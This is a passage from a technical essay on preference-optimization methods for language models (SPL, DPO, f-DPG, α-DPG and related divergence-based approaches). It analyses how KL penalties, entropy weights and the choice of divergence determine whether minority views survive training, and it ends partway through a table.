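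On tasks where a program can check the answers, researchers can also separate useful narrowing from harmful narrowing. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes the entropy a model loses by giving fewer wrong answers from the variety it loses among correct ones, and proposes a KL penalty only on the loss of variety among correct answers. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer half the time and each of two correct answers a quarter of the time. If training removes the wrong answer and the model then gives each correct answer half the time, entropy falls from 1.5 bits to 1 bit, but the correct answers are as varied as before. For opinions, no program can identify the answers whose variety the penalty should protect.

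Replay has the same problem. A developer could store a reference model's answers to contested questions and keep training on them, which would tend to preserve that model's mix of views on those questions. But if the reference model opposed the phone ban in only 1% of its responses, replay would keep that share at 1%. It is unknown whether training on some contested questions would also preserve the mix of views on others, because the experiments here measured transfer only between tasks with correct answers.

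## Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

Raising β protects a minority answer under any of these penalties, but it has a cost. As *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, a larger β also holds the policy near the reference model, which is less well aligned with human preferences. Under reverse KL, one number controls both effects because the divergence is the difference between two terms:

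$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{-\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}_{\text{cross-entropy } H(\pi,\,\pi_{\text{ref}})} \;-\; \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)\Big)}_{\text{entropy } H(\pi)}.$$

The cross-entropy is low when the policy's responses are probable under the reference model, and the entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. Because the KL is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, subtracting β times the KL from the reward penalizes cross-entropy and rewards entropy with the same weight.

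Only the entropy term favors a spread of answers. Without it, the objective would be the average of r(y) + β log π_ref(y) over the policy's samples, and the best policy would always give the response with the highest sum. If all rewards were equal, that would be the reference model's most probable response.

### A separate weight on entropy

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the two terms separate weights. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximizes

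$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \tau H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where τ is the entropy weight. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so r(y) − τ log π(y) + β log π_ref(y) has the same value for every response. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\tau}\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

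Setting τ = β recovers the standard policy. The substitution that DPO uses removes Z(x) here too and leaves the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\tau\,\ell - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Here ℓ = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) is the policy's log-ratio for the two responses, and ℓ_ref is the reference model's. The only change from DPO is that τ replaces β in front of ℓ.

If a share p(y) of raters prefers answer y in a choice between two, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)^{β/τ} p(y)^{1/τ}. At τ = 1, the raters' shares enter this product unchanged, and the reference model's shares enter it raised to the power β. With an even reference model, the policy then reproduces the raters' split exactly. For the 80/20 split on the phone ban and β = 0.1, the minority answer gets:

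| τ | τ/β | Even reference model | Reference model opposes the ban in 1% of responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (DPO) | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 20% | 14% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 22% | 16% |

The last column shows the benefit of separate weights. Standard training with β = 1 also reproduces the raters' split when the reference model is even, but when the reference model is lopsided, the minority answer gets only 0.25%. With SPL at τ = 1 and β = 0.1, it gets 14%, because the reference model's 99-to-1 odds shrink to about 1.6 to 1. Doubling the entropy weight from DPO's value to τ = 0.2 is not nearly enough, because the policy still raises the raters' 4-to-1 odds to the fifth power, which makes them 1,024 to 1.

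The match at τ = 1 also depends on how many wordings each view has. Suppose the reference model supports and opposes the ban equally often, but spreads its support evenly over 1,000 wordings and its opposition evenly over 100. The wording counts don't matter in standard training, because the reference probabilities within each view add up to one half. With τ = 1 and β = 0.1, SPL raises each wording's reference probability to the power 0.1 before adding them, which favors the view with more wordings by a factor of about 8. Opposition then gets 3% instead of 20%. If the wording counts were swapped, opposition would get 67%.

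With more than two answers, the result also requires the Bradley-Terry model to fit the raters' choices, because an entropy weight can only preserve the proportions implied by the fitted rewards. In the earlier example with three phone policies, 55% of raters ranked an all-day ban first, 45% ranked an in-class ban first and nobody ranked no ban first. If each pair is compared equally often, the reference model gives all three policies equal probability and τ = 1, the all-day ban gets 33% of responses, the in-class ban 55% and no ban 12%.

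### Temperature over whole responses and over tokens

DPO's optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)e^{r(y)/β}, so SPL's is proportional to DPO's raised to the power β/τ. Slocum and colleagues call τ/β the "global temperature" because it flattens the distribution over whole responses. Ordinary sampling temperature instead flattens and renormalizes the next-token distribution at every step.

The two can give very different results. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes", it continues sensibly 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of 1,000 nonsensical tokens with equal probability. After "No", it always continues in the same sensible way.

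| | Sensible "Yes" | Sensible "No" | Nonsense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Token-level temperature 2 | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Global temperature 2 | 8% | 7% | 85% |

Token-level temperature reverses the order of the two sensible answers, because the nonsensical tokens take probability only from "Yes". Global temperature always preserves the order of whole responses, which Slocum and colleagues consider an important advantage. But it doesn't protect against nonsense, and in this example it produces more nonsense than token-level temperature does.

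SPL's better coherence in practice must therefore have another cause. A likely one is that the loss compares only responses in the preference dataset, which are mostly fluent. Little in training would raise the probability of random token strings, even if they would be more probable at the theoretical optimum.

### Chat, mathematics and calibration

For the chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on HH-RLHF for 5,000 steps with β = 0.1. They varied the global temperature from 1 to 11 and compared SPL with DPO sampled at token-level temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They measured quality by win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of mostly technical requests, by the score from a separate reward model, and by cross-entropy with the reference model. They measured diversity across 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, using the distance between embeddings and GPT-4o-mini's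 ratings of logical disagreement and variety of content.

SPL had a better trade-off than temperature-scaled DPO in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Other sampling methods that cut off improbable tokens narrowed the gap, but SPL beat all of them in six of the nine pairings. SPL also lost quality as the global temperature rose, but its responses never became mostly nonsensical.

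Slocum and colleagues also tested f-DPO, which extends DPO to other divergences, at seven settings from reverse to forward KL. They describe SPL as always competitive or better across their measures. They stopped at forward KL because going further along the α-divergence family produced incoherent text. In the 80/20 case at β = 0.1, the formulas give the minority view a share of 3.5% under forward KL and 3% under SPL at a global temperature of 4, so f-DPO can protect a minority view about as well as a moderate SPL setting. SPL can raise that share further, until it matches or exceeds the view's share among the raters.

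The mathematics experiment started from a Mistral-7B model after supervised fine-tuning and trained it on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of chat and reasoning preferences. Each model made 128 attempts at problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder, competition-style problems). The table shows the percentage solved with one attempt or with at least one of 128 attempts:

| Method | GSM8K easy, 1 | GSM8K medium, 128 | GSM8K hard, 128 | MATH hard, 128 |
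| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 34.2% | 85.3% | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 26.4% | 80.2% | 54.1% | 30.6% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.1 | 24.3% | 81.1% | 58.3% | 29.2% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.2 | 21.9% | 74.4% | 43.1% | 31.9% |

SPL helped only on hard problems when the model had many attempts, and the better of its two settings differed between the datasets. DPO was clearly best when the model had one attempt at an easy problem. With min-p sampling, which removes tokens much less probable than the most likely one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems.

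SPL also improved calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. On the multiple-choice tests TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the model more overconfident than it was before preference training. SPL models with higher global temperatures were better calibrated than the starting model and about as accurate as the DPO model. This is encouraging for distributional pluralism, but matching confidence to accuracy on factual questions is a different task from matching how common different opinions are.

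### The Political Compass test

The experiment most relevant to opinions used the Political Compass, an online test of 60 statements on economic and social issues. Each model wrote 32 open-ended responses to each statement, and GPT-4o-mini scored every response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Slocum and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each statement. For the median statement, SPL at a global temperature of 2 and DPO at a token-level temperature of 1.4 had a similar spread, which was wider than ordinary DPO's, but SPL's responses were more coherent.

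Standard deviation measures spread without regard to which view is more common. A model that agrees with a statement in 80% of responses and disagrees in 20% has the same standard deviation as one that does the reverse. The experiment didn't compare the answers with those of any population, so it can't show that SPL represented people's views more accurately.

The size of the effect is also hard to attribute to the formula. At τ = 0.2, an 80/20 split among raters gives the minority view a probability of about 0.1%, so a sample of 32 responses would include no example of it 97% of the time. A 55/45 split would give the minority view 27%. The extra spread could therefore come from statements on which the model's implied rewards were nearly equal, or from training that stopped short of its optimum. HH-RLHF isn't a survey of political opinion, so there is no particular reason to expect the implied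 rewards to match the public's views.

The scoring adds further uncertainty. The scale has no midpoint, and GPT-4o-mini scored a DPO response that discussed the importance of both class and nationality as disagreement with the claim that class divides people more than nationality. Changes in tone can also move a response from "agree" to "strongly agree", which increases the spread of scores without a change in position. One high-temperature DPO response to the same statement turned into fragments of code and run-together words, yet GPT-4o-mini scored it as strong agreement. Some of the apparent variety in DPO's opinions at that temperature may therefore be incoherence.

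### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) had already derived an entropy term in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* by asking which penalty would make the policy match the raters' preferences. They call a policy preference-matching if π(y) = e^{r(y)}/Σe^{r(y′)}, and look for a function R such that maximizing the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) produces this policy.

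At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every response. Matching requires r = log π plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log\pi + \text{constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

Averaging over the policy's responses turns the terms with C₁ and C₂ into constants, which don't affect the best policy. The average of −log π is the entropy, so the objective is reward plus entropy, which is SPL with τ = 1 and β = 0. The match is exact for any reference model because the objective doesn't contain one.

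Xiao and colleagues argue that the standard penalty is biased even with a perfect reward model, because the policy inherits the reference model's imbalance. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model gives nearly all the probability to one of two responses, and the trained policy then virtually never produces the other. Switching to another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias. Their formula for those divergences leaves out the constant Λ, but the conclusion holds. With forward KL at β = 1, the policy doesn't reproduce the raters' split even if the reference model gives both responses equal probability.

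To see whether this happens in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. The reference models usually gave one response almost all of the pair's probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suggest that differences in length may explain the reference models' imbalance. If each token has a probability of about one half, 20 extra tokens make a response about a million times less probable. An imbalance between two responses is weak evidence about how often a model expresses each view, since it could express a view often through many long responses that are each very improbable.

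Training with the plain entropy term produced unnatural text. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so high values mean the text is hard to predict. This happens because there are so many possible responses. OPT's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, so nonsense would need a reward about 108 lower than a good answer's just to make all the nonsense together no more likely than that one answer. Reward models are trained on fluent text, which doesn't teach them to make such fine distinctions among random strings.

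The remedy, conditional preference matching, uses the reference model again. It applies the entropy term only to responses whose reference probability is above a threshold, and the usual KL penalty to the rest. In theory, the policy then matches the reward model's preferences among the responses above the threshold. The experiments used thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5, but at most ten responses to a prompt can have a probability of 0.1 or more, so they presumably applied the rule token by token.

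The researchers measured success by a matching divergence, the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two sampled responses and the reward model's preference between them. In these experiments, they divided the rewards by β. These are the two results they emphasize:

| Model | Training | Matching divergence | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
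| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Standard | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Conditional, threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Standard | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Conditional, threshold 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The matching divergence fell by 29% and 41%. But the larger drop came with rewards multiplied by ten, which lowers the target probability of the minority view in an 80/20 split from 20% to about one in a million. Xiao and colleagues argue that rescaled rewards may better approximate people's true preferences, but testing this would require comparing them with the raters' actual choices.

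Measured entropy was lower than under standard training in all 18 conditional runs, even though the method adds an entropy term. The values are probably averages per token, since they are so small. Multiplying them by response length suggests that the Llama model's total entropy rose from about 113 to 201, mostly because its responses were more than twice as long. Longer responses have more tokens that can vary, so a model can increase the entropy term without expressing more views.

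### Why closeness to the reference model still matters

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, removed the reference model and divided the entropy bonus by response length so that the models wouldn't be rewarded for verbosity. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, every model trained with the entropy bonus over-optimized, exploiting errors in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. At a tenth of that learning rate, the smallest model improved, but it did equally well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point at any setting.

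A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls the policy back toward it. An entropy bonus gives a response more reward as that response becomes less probable, regardless of how far the policy is from the reference model. Each configuration had only one run, so some differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

The same paper shows that adding length normalization and a fixed margin between the two responses to the entropy objective gives SimPO, a popular method without a reference model. SimPO works well on fixed datasets. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed responses and the margin partly substitute for the reference model in that setting, and that this protection disappears when the policy trains on its own new responses.

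Later methods keep the separate entropy weight in various forms. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this weight to agents that write code over many steps. In its analysis, DPO leaves the relative frequencies of equally rewarded correct solutions as they were in the reference model, and a larger entropy weight evens them out. For instance, at a global temperature of 2, an 80/20 split in the reference model becomes 67/33.

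Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, turn the problem around by maximizing entropy while requiring a minimum expected reward. They propose one version without a reference model, QEMPO, and one with a limit on KL, QEMPO-KL. They trained four Qwen and Llama models on UltraFeedback and compared these methods with SPL. The results for the two larger models, with diversity averaged over wording, meaning and syntax and GPT-4o scoring quality out of 10, were:

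| Training | Qwen2.5-7B diversity | Qwen2.5-7B quality | Llama-3.1-8B diversity | Llama-3.1-8B quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.3 | 7.78 | 39.5 | 7.67 |
| Standard | 37.0 | 7.90 | 38.0 | 7.80 |
| SPL | 40.8 | 7.82 | 37.2 | 6.71 |
| QEMPO | 38.7 | 7.92 | 39.2 | 7.84 |
| QEMPO-KL | 38.3 | 7.96 | 39.7 | 7.31 |

SPL gave the most diversity on Qwen and the least on Llama, where quality also fell sharply. Pan and colleagues attribute this instability to SPL's separation of the two terms. But collecting the coefficients in QEMPO-KL's loss gives the SPL loss, with τ = 0.014 and β = 0.01 in these experiments. The difference between the SPL and QEMPO-KL rows must come from the chosen weights or other details of training. Sensitivity to the settings is therefore a better explanation than the separation itself. All of these entropy weights are also far too small for proportional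 representation. At τ = 0.014, an 80/20 split among raters becomes odds of 4⁷¹ to 1.

### When disagreement is noise

An entropy weight of 1 preserves the raters' mistakes along with their opinions. Suppose the question has a correct answer, and each rater picks it 80% of the time and makes a careless error otherwise. With an even reference model, the policy gives the wrong answer 20% of the time at τ = 1, but only about once in a million responses at τ = β = 0.1. Similarly, a majority vote among many careless raters would almost always be right.

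Slocum and colleagues raise this objection as a possible reason why SPL did best at settings between standard training and τ = 1. Raters of the HH-RLHF data disagreed 37% of the time, and the paper cites work attributing much of this to random error. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, a 37% disagreement rate would mean a split of about 75 to 25. A fully proportional policy would then give the less popular response a quarter of the time, whatever the cause of the disagreement.

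Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, found evidence that lower entropy can help. They used the same loss as SPL but mostly set τ slightly below β. In tests on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model, averaged over three runs, setting τ/β to 0.9 reduced entropy from 1.32 to 1.11. Accuracy rose from 26.4% to 28.8% on GSM8K and from 59.6% to 60.9% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, though the GSM8K difference is well within the variation between runs. When the model had more than 100 attempts at coding problems, where several solutions can be correct, a ratio of 1.1 did better. Omura and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the ratio according to the task.

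These results support sharpening on tasks with correct answers, but they don't show how much of the disagreement over contested questions is error. *Diverging Preferences* traced most of the disagreement it studied to unclear prompts and differences of taste, and majority weighting would remove that disagreement along with the mistakes. Xiao and colleagues call for preference matching only where there is no single correct answer. To follow that rule, a developer has to sort prompts before choosing τ. Pooled comparisons aren't enough to do this, because careless raters and divided ones can produce the same reward gap.

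## Fitting a model to a target distribution with forward, reverse, alpha and skew divergences

The methods so far start from a reward, and the final distribution follows from the penalty and the entropy weight. Developers can also choose a target distribution first and train the policy to match it. For the phone ban, the target might be 80% support and 20% opposition. If the policy can't match the target exactly, the divergence used for fitting affects which compromise training reaches.

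### Penalized training as inference

Ordinary preference optimization already fits the model to a target distribution, although developers rarely write that target down. Maximizing reward r minus a reverse KL penalty with weight β is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL between the policy and π*, the reference model reweighted by e^{r/β}. Any change that raises the penalized reward therefore brings the policy closer to π* in reverse KL, even if the policy can never reach π*.

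Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, e^{r/β} is the weight of evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence and notes that the same mathematical proof justifies variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the closest distribution a model can represent.

The Bayesian reading also explains why a small β suppresses minority views so strongly. At β = 0.1, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the majority view because the formula counts the raters' 80/20 split ten times, as if each count were independent evidence.

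Once the target distribution is explicit, reinforcement learning is only one way to reach it. A developer could also sample from the reference model and reject some of the responses, or fit the policy with a different divergence. Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF succeeds because it fits the policy to a target distribution. Their reasons are that maximizing reward without a divergence leads to collapse, while fitting a target works without reinforcement learning.

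### DPO fits its target by forward KL

DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF with a reverse KL penalty, but it approaches that solution by a forward KL fit. A single pair of responses shows why. Let q be the preference for the supporting answer that the policy implies, σ(β times the difference in log-ratios). If 80% of raters prefer that answer, the average DPO loss is

$$-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q) = \mathrm{KL}\big((0.8,\,0.2)\,\|\,(q,\,1-q)\big) + 0.50.$$

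The constant 0.50 is the entropy of the raters' split, so minimizing the loss means minimizing the forward KL from the raters' preferences to the policy's implied preferences.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, extend this result to many responses. They replace DPO's single pair with K responses sampled from the reference model, and its single winner with proportions based on the reward. As K grows, the gradient of the loss approaches the gradient of

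$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}}{Z}\;\Big\|\;\frac{\pi^{\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta}}{Z'}\right),$$

where Z and Z′ make each distribution add up to 1. The distribution on the right is a smoothed version of the policy, partway between the policy and the reference model.

This forward KL does little for minority views because it fits the smoothed policy, rather than the policy itself, to the raters. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, the distribution on the left gives the opposing answer 20%. The smoothed policy matches this perfectly when the policy's own odds against the opposing answer are 4¹⁰ to 1, which means the model opposes the ban only about once in a million responses.

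Ji and colleagues consider forward KL the wrong direction for alignment and propose a method called EXO (efficient exact optimization), which fits by reverse KL. They trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those of the starting model and with the summaries people preferred in the dataset:

| Method | Trained on | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against preferred summaries |
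| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Preference pairs | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| EXO | Preference pairs | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| PPO | Reward model | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| DPO, generalized | Reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| EXO | Reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% |

These win rates measure quality, not variety. Ji and colleagues accept that forward KL gives more diverse samples, but argue that the added diversity is worthwhile only if the extra samples are good. On one movie-review prompt, they estimated that DPO gave too much probability to responses that the reference model rarely produces.

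EXO's version for preference pairs could also distort a split among raters. The reverse KL to a single vote would be infinite, so Ji and colleagues soften each vote to 1 − ε for the winner and ε for the loser. If 80% of the votes go to one answer, the implied odds that minimize the loss are ((1 − ε)/ε)^{0.6} to 1. With ε = 0.01, the implied preference is about 94/6, and a smaller ε makes it more extreme. DPO's forward KL recovers 80/20 from the same votes.

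### When a policy has to compromise

The forward and reverse directions give different results for the votes because no single preference can match both a vote for the ban and a vote against it. A policy too limited to match its target can also only approximate it, and "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe the two kinds of approximation.

Suppose every response has two sentences, and a very limited policy chooses the position of each sentence independently. The target supports the ban in both sentences 80% of the time, opposes it in both 20% of the time and never contradicts itself. The best fits are:

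| | Supports throughout | Opposes throughout | Contradicts itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Forward KL fit | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Reverse KL fit | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Forward KL matches the share of supporting sentences at each position but produces many incoherent responses. Reverse KL is infinite if the policy can produce a self-contradictory response, so the best fit expresses only the majority view, which has a lower divergence than the minority view (0.22 against 1.61). Neither fit comes close to expressing the minority view coherently 20% of the time.

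*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) tested a larger example of this kind. The outputs were sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence was correct if its first and last digits matched. The policy conditioned each digit only on the one before it. Training maximized correctness with a reverse KL penalty for diverging from a base model that was correct about 35% of the time. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one. The best forward KL fit to the base model's correct outputs was much broader, but it was correct only 39% of the time.

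A flexible policy can still collapse if training doesn't reach the optimum. Dymetman repeated the experiment with a policy that conditioned on both earlier digits, so it could match the target exactly. At small β, training from the base model again collapsed the policy to nearly a single sequence. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests that the training path caused it.

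How much this matters for opinions depends on what current models can't represent. Ji et al. and Dymetman both cite a proof that models that write one token at a time can't match every possible target distribution. But to answer a yes-or-no question, a model only has to give its opening words the right probabilities and then stay consistent with them, which is easy for a modern model. If it drops one side of the phone ban debate, the reason is probably not a lack of capacity.

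A more plausible limit is that the model may not capture how opinion differs from one question to the next. If it gives the same distribution of answers to two questions, on which the public splits 80/20 and 99/1, a forward KL fit gives the minority view 10.5% on both, and a reverse KL fit gives it 4.8%. Forward KL averages the probabilities, while reverse KL averages their logarithms, which pulls the result toward the more lopsided split.

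### Fitting any target with f-DPG

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) introduced f-DPG (f-distributional policy gradient), a general algorithm for fitting a model to a target distribution. Changing the divergence in f-DPG changes only how training approaches a fixed target, whereas in the similarly named f-DPO it changes the penalty and therefore the ideal policy.

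The target p can be any distribution whose relative probabilities a developer can calculate. One option is the usual π*. Another specifies how often a feature should appear, as in

$$p(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda\phi(y)},$$

where φ(y) is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and λ is set to give the desired frequency. Of all distributions with that frequency, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the reference model. If the reference model opposes the phone ban in 1% of responses and the developer wants 20%, e^λ has to be 24.75. Every opposing response then becomes 24.75 times as likely relative to the supporting ones, and the mix of wordings within each view stays the same.

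Since sampling from p directly is usually impossible, f-DPG learns from the policy's own samples. Differentiating the divergence gives

$$\nabla D_f(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_y f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right)\nabla\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right].$$

This has the form of an ordinary reinforcement learning update with −f′(π/p) in place of the reward. At each step, the algorithm samples responses, estimates the constant that normalizes p, calculates this pseudo-reward for each response, subtracts a baseline to reduce noise, and updates the policy.

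Suppose the target opposes the ban 20% of the time and the policy does so 1% of the time. Leaving out constants that don't affect the average update, the pseudo-rewards are:

| Fitting divergence | Pseudo-reward for opposing | Pseudo-reward for supporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 20 | 0.81 |
| Reverse KL | 3.0 | −0.21 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 2.4 | −0.10 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 |

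All four divergences favor the underrepresented view, and forward KL does so most strongly. But only one sample in a hundred opposes the ban, so under forward KL the update depends heavily on whether a batch happens to include one.

Go and colleagues compared these four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 small. When the target favored positive sentiment, reverse KL reached the highest sentiment score and the lowest entropy, but it failed to reduce the other three divergences from the target. In a task that required the model to use a particular word, forward KL did worse than the alternatives even when success was measured by forward KL itself. They attribute this to its noisy pseudo-rewards. Across the tasks whose trade-offs they plotted, reverse KL gave high alignment with little diversity, forward KL gave the opposite, and Jensen-Shannon was consistently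 among the best compromises. On the sentiment task, this ordering held for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

Jensen-Shannon succeeds here even though it did poorly as a penalty, where it left the minority answer less probability than either direction of KL did. When used for fitting, it has the same ideal solution as the other divergences, so its moderate pseudo-rewards make training steadier without lowering the share that the target gives to the minority answer.

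Go and colleagues also tested a policy with the same architecture as the target, to separate the effects of noise from those of limited capacity. Forward KL still lagged, while reverse KL lost entropy early and then recovered it. The first result suggests that noise was an important reason forward KL lagged, and the second fits the view that mode-seeking lasts only when the policy can't match its target.

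### Targets that exclude wrong answers

For tasks with checkable answers, an attractive target is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, define it as

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,v(x,y),$$

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one correct proof was four times as likely as another before filtering, it is still four times as likely afterwards. Their method, α-DPG, fits this target with an α-divergence. They number α in the opposite direction, but here, as before, 0 is reverse KL and 1 is forward KL.

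They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and tested it on 200 others. The table shows the chance of solving a problem in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts:

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
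| α = 0.001 (almost reverse KL) | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| α = 0.1 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 64.8% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.75 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 1 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% |

Changing α traded accuracy on a single attempt for the chance of eventually finding a proof. Each problem counts for half a percentage point, so α = 0.75 and α = 0.001 differ by 14 problems in the last column. The divergence clearly affected training, but GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty, set high, preserved nearly as much coverage as α = 0.75, with a gap of only 3 problems.

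None of these policies came close to the target distribution, whose outputs are always correct. The results therefore reflect limited training rather than what each divergence would ultimately produce. Kruszewski and colleagues don't know whether the policies differ because the model couldn't match the target or because training followed different paths. They suggest testing this by moving gradually from forward toward reverse KL during training.

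Dymetman, a coauthor of that paper, argues separately that reverse KL can't be used with this target. A standard language model gives every possible response some probability. For a wrong answer, p is zero, so log(π/p) is infinite and so is the whole divergence. It is infinite whether a policy is wrong once in a billion responses or half the time, so minimizing it doesn't favor the more accurate policy. Forward KL is finite because it averages only over responses with nonzero probability under the target.

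The usual reverse KL objective avoids an infinite divergence by using a softened target, π*, which gives wrong answers a little probability. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, β = 0.1 and a reference model that is right half the time, the softened target is wrong only about once in 22,000 responses. The impossibility therefore matters little in practice for a perfectly flexible policy, and the danger comes instead from the small β needed to make the target so accurate.

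In the phone ban debate, this can remove a view. Suppose a developer wants to filter out errors, so a response gets a reward of 1 if it contains no false claims and 0 otherwise. In the reference model, 80% of responses support the ban and 20% oppose it. The policy makes false claims slightly more often when it opposes the ban, and training can't remove this gap. Dropping the opposing view adds ln(1/0.80) = 0.22 to the reverse KL from the reference model. At β = 0.01, a policy that can only keep the 80/20 split or drop the opposing view will drop it if doing so raises the share of responses without false claims by more than 0.22 percentage points.

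Dymetman presents collapse under small β as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. The alternative, an exact forward KL fit, is hard to carry out because it needs samples from the target or a good approximation to them. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) approximate this fit within each group of sampled responses. They give each response a target share proportional to the exponential of its reward, then penalize the squared difference between that share and the policy's relative probability for the response. They add this penalty to GRPO.

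On a set of hard optimization problems such as route planning, the method scored 43.9% for solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. It may help a model explore, but it doesn't reproduce chosen proportions of views. A view that never appears in a group of responses gets no share of the target. The method also uses each response's average log-probability per token, so an 80/20 split on that scale between two 100-token answers makes one whole answer 4¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the other.

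### Skew divergences and distillation

Li and colleagues chose squared differences because a forward KL gradient can become extremely large when the policy nearly stops producing an answer. Skew divergences address the same problem by mixing the two distributions before comparing them. With s as the mixing share,

$$\text{skew KL} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,s\,p + (1-s)\,\pi\big), \qquad \text{skew reverse KL} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,(1-s)\,p + s\,\pi\big).$$

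*DistiLLM* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses these divergences for distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" whose distribution is the target p. *SelecTKD* (2025) shows that the ideal student still equals the teacher for any s below 1, so skewing doesn't change the target.

It does change the cost of missing part of the target. Suppose the teacher supports the phone ban 80% of the time and opposes it 20%, and the student has dropped the minority view completely. With s = 0.1, the mixture is 98% support and 2% opposition. The divergences are then:

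| Divergence | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | ln(1/0.80) | 0.22 |
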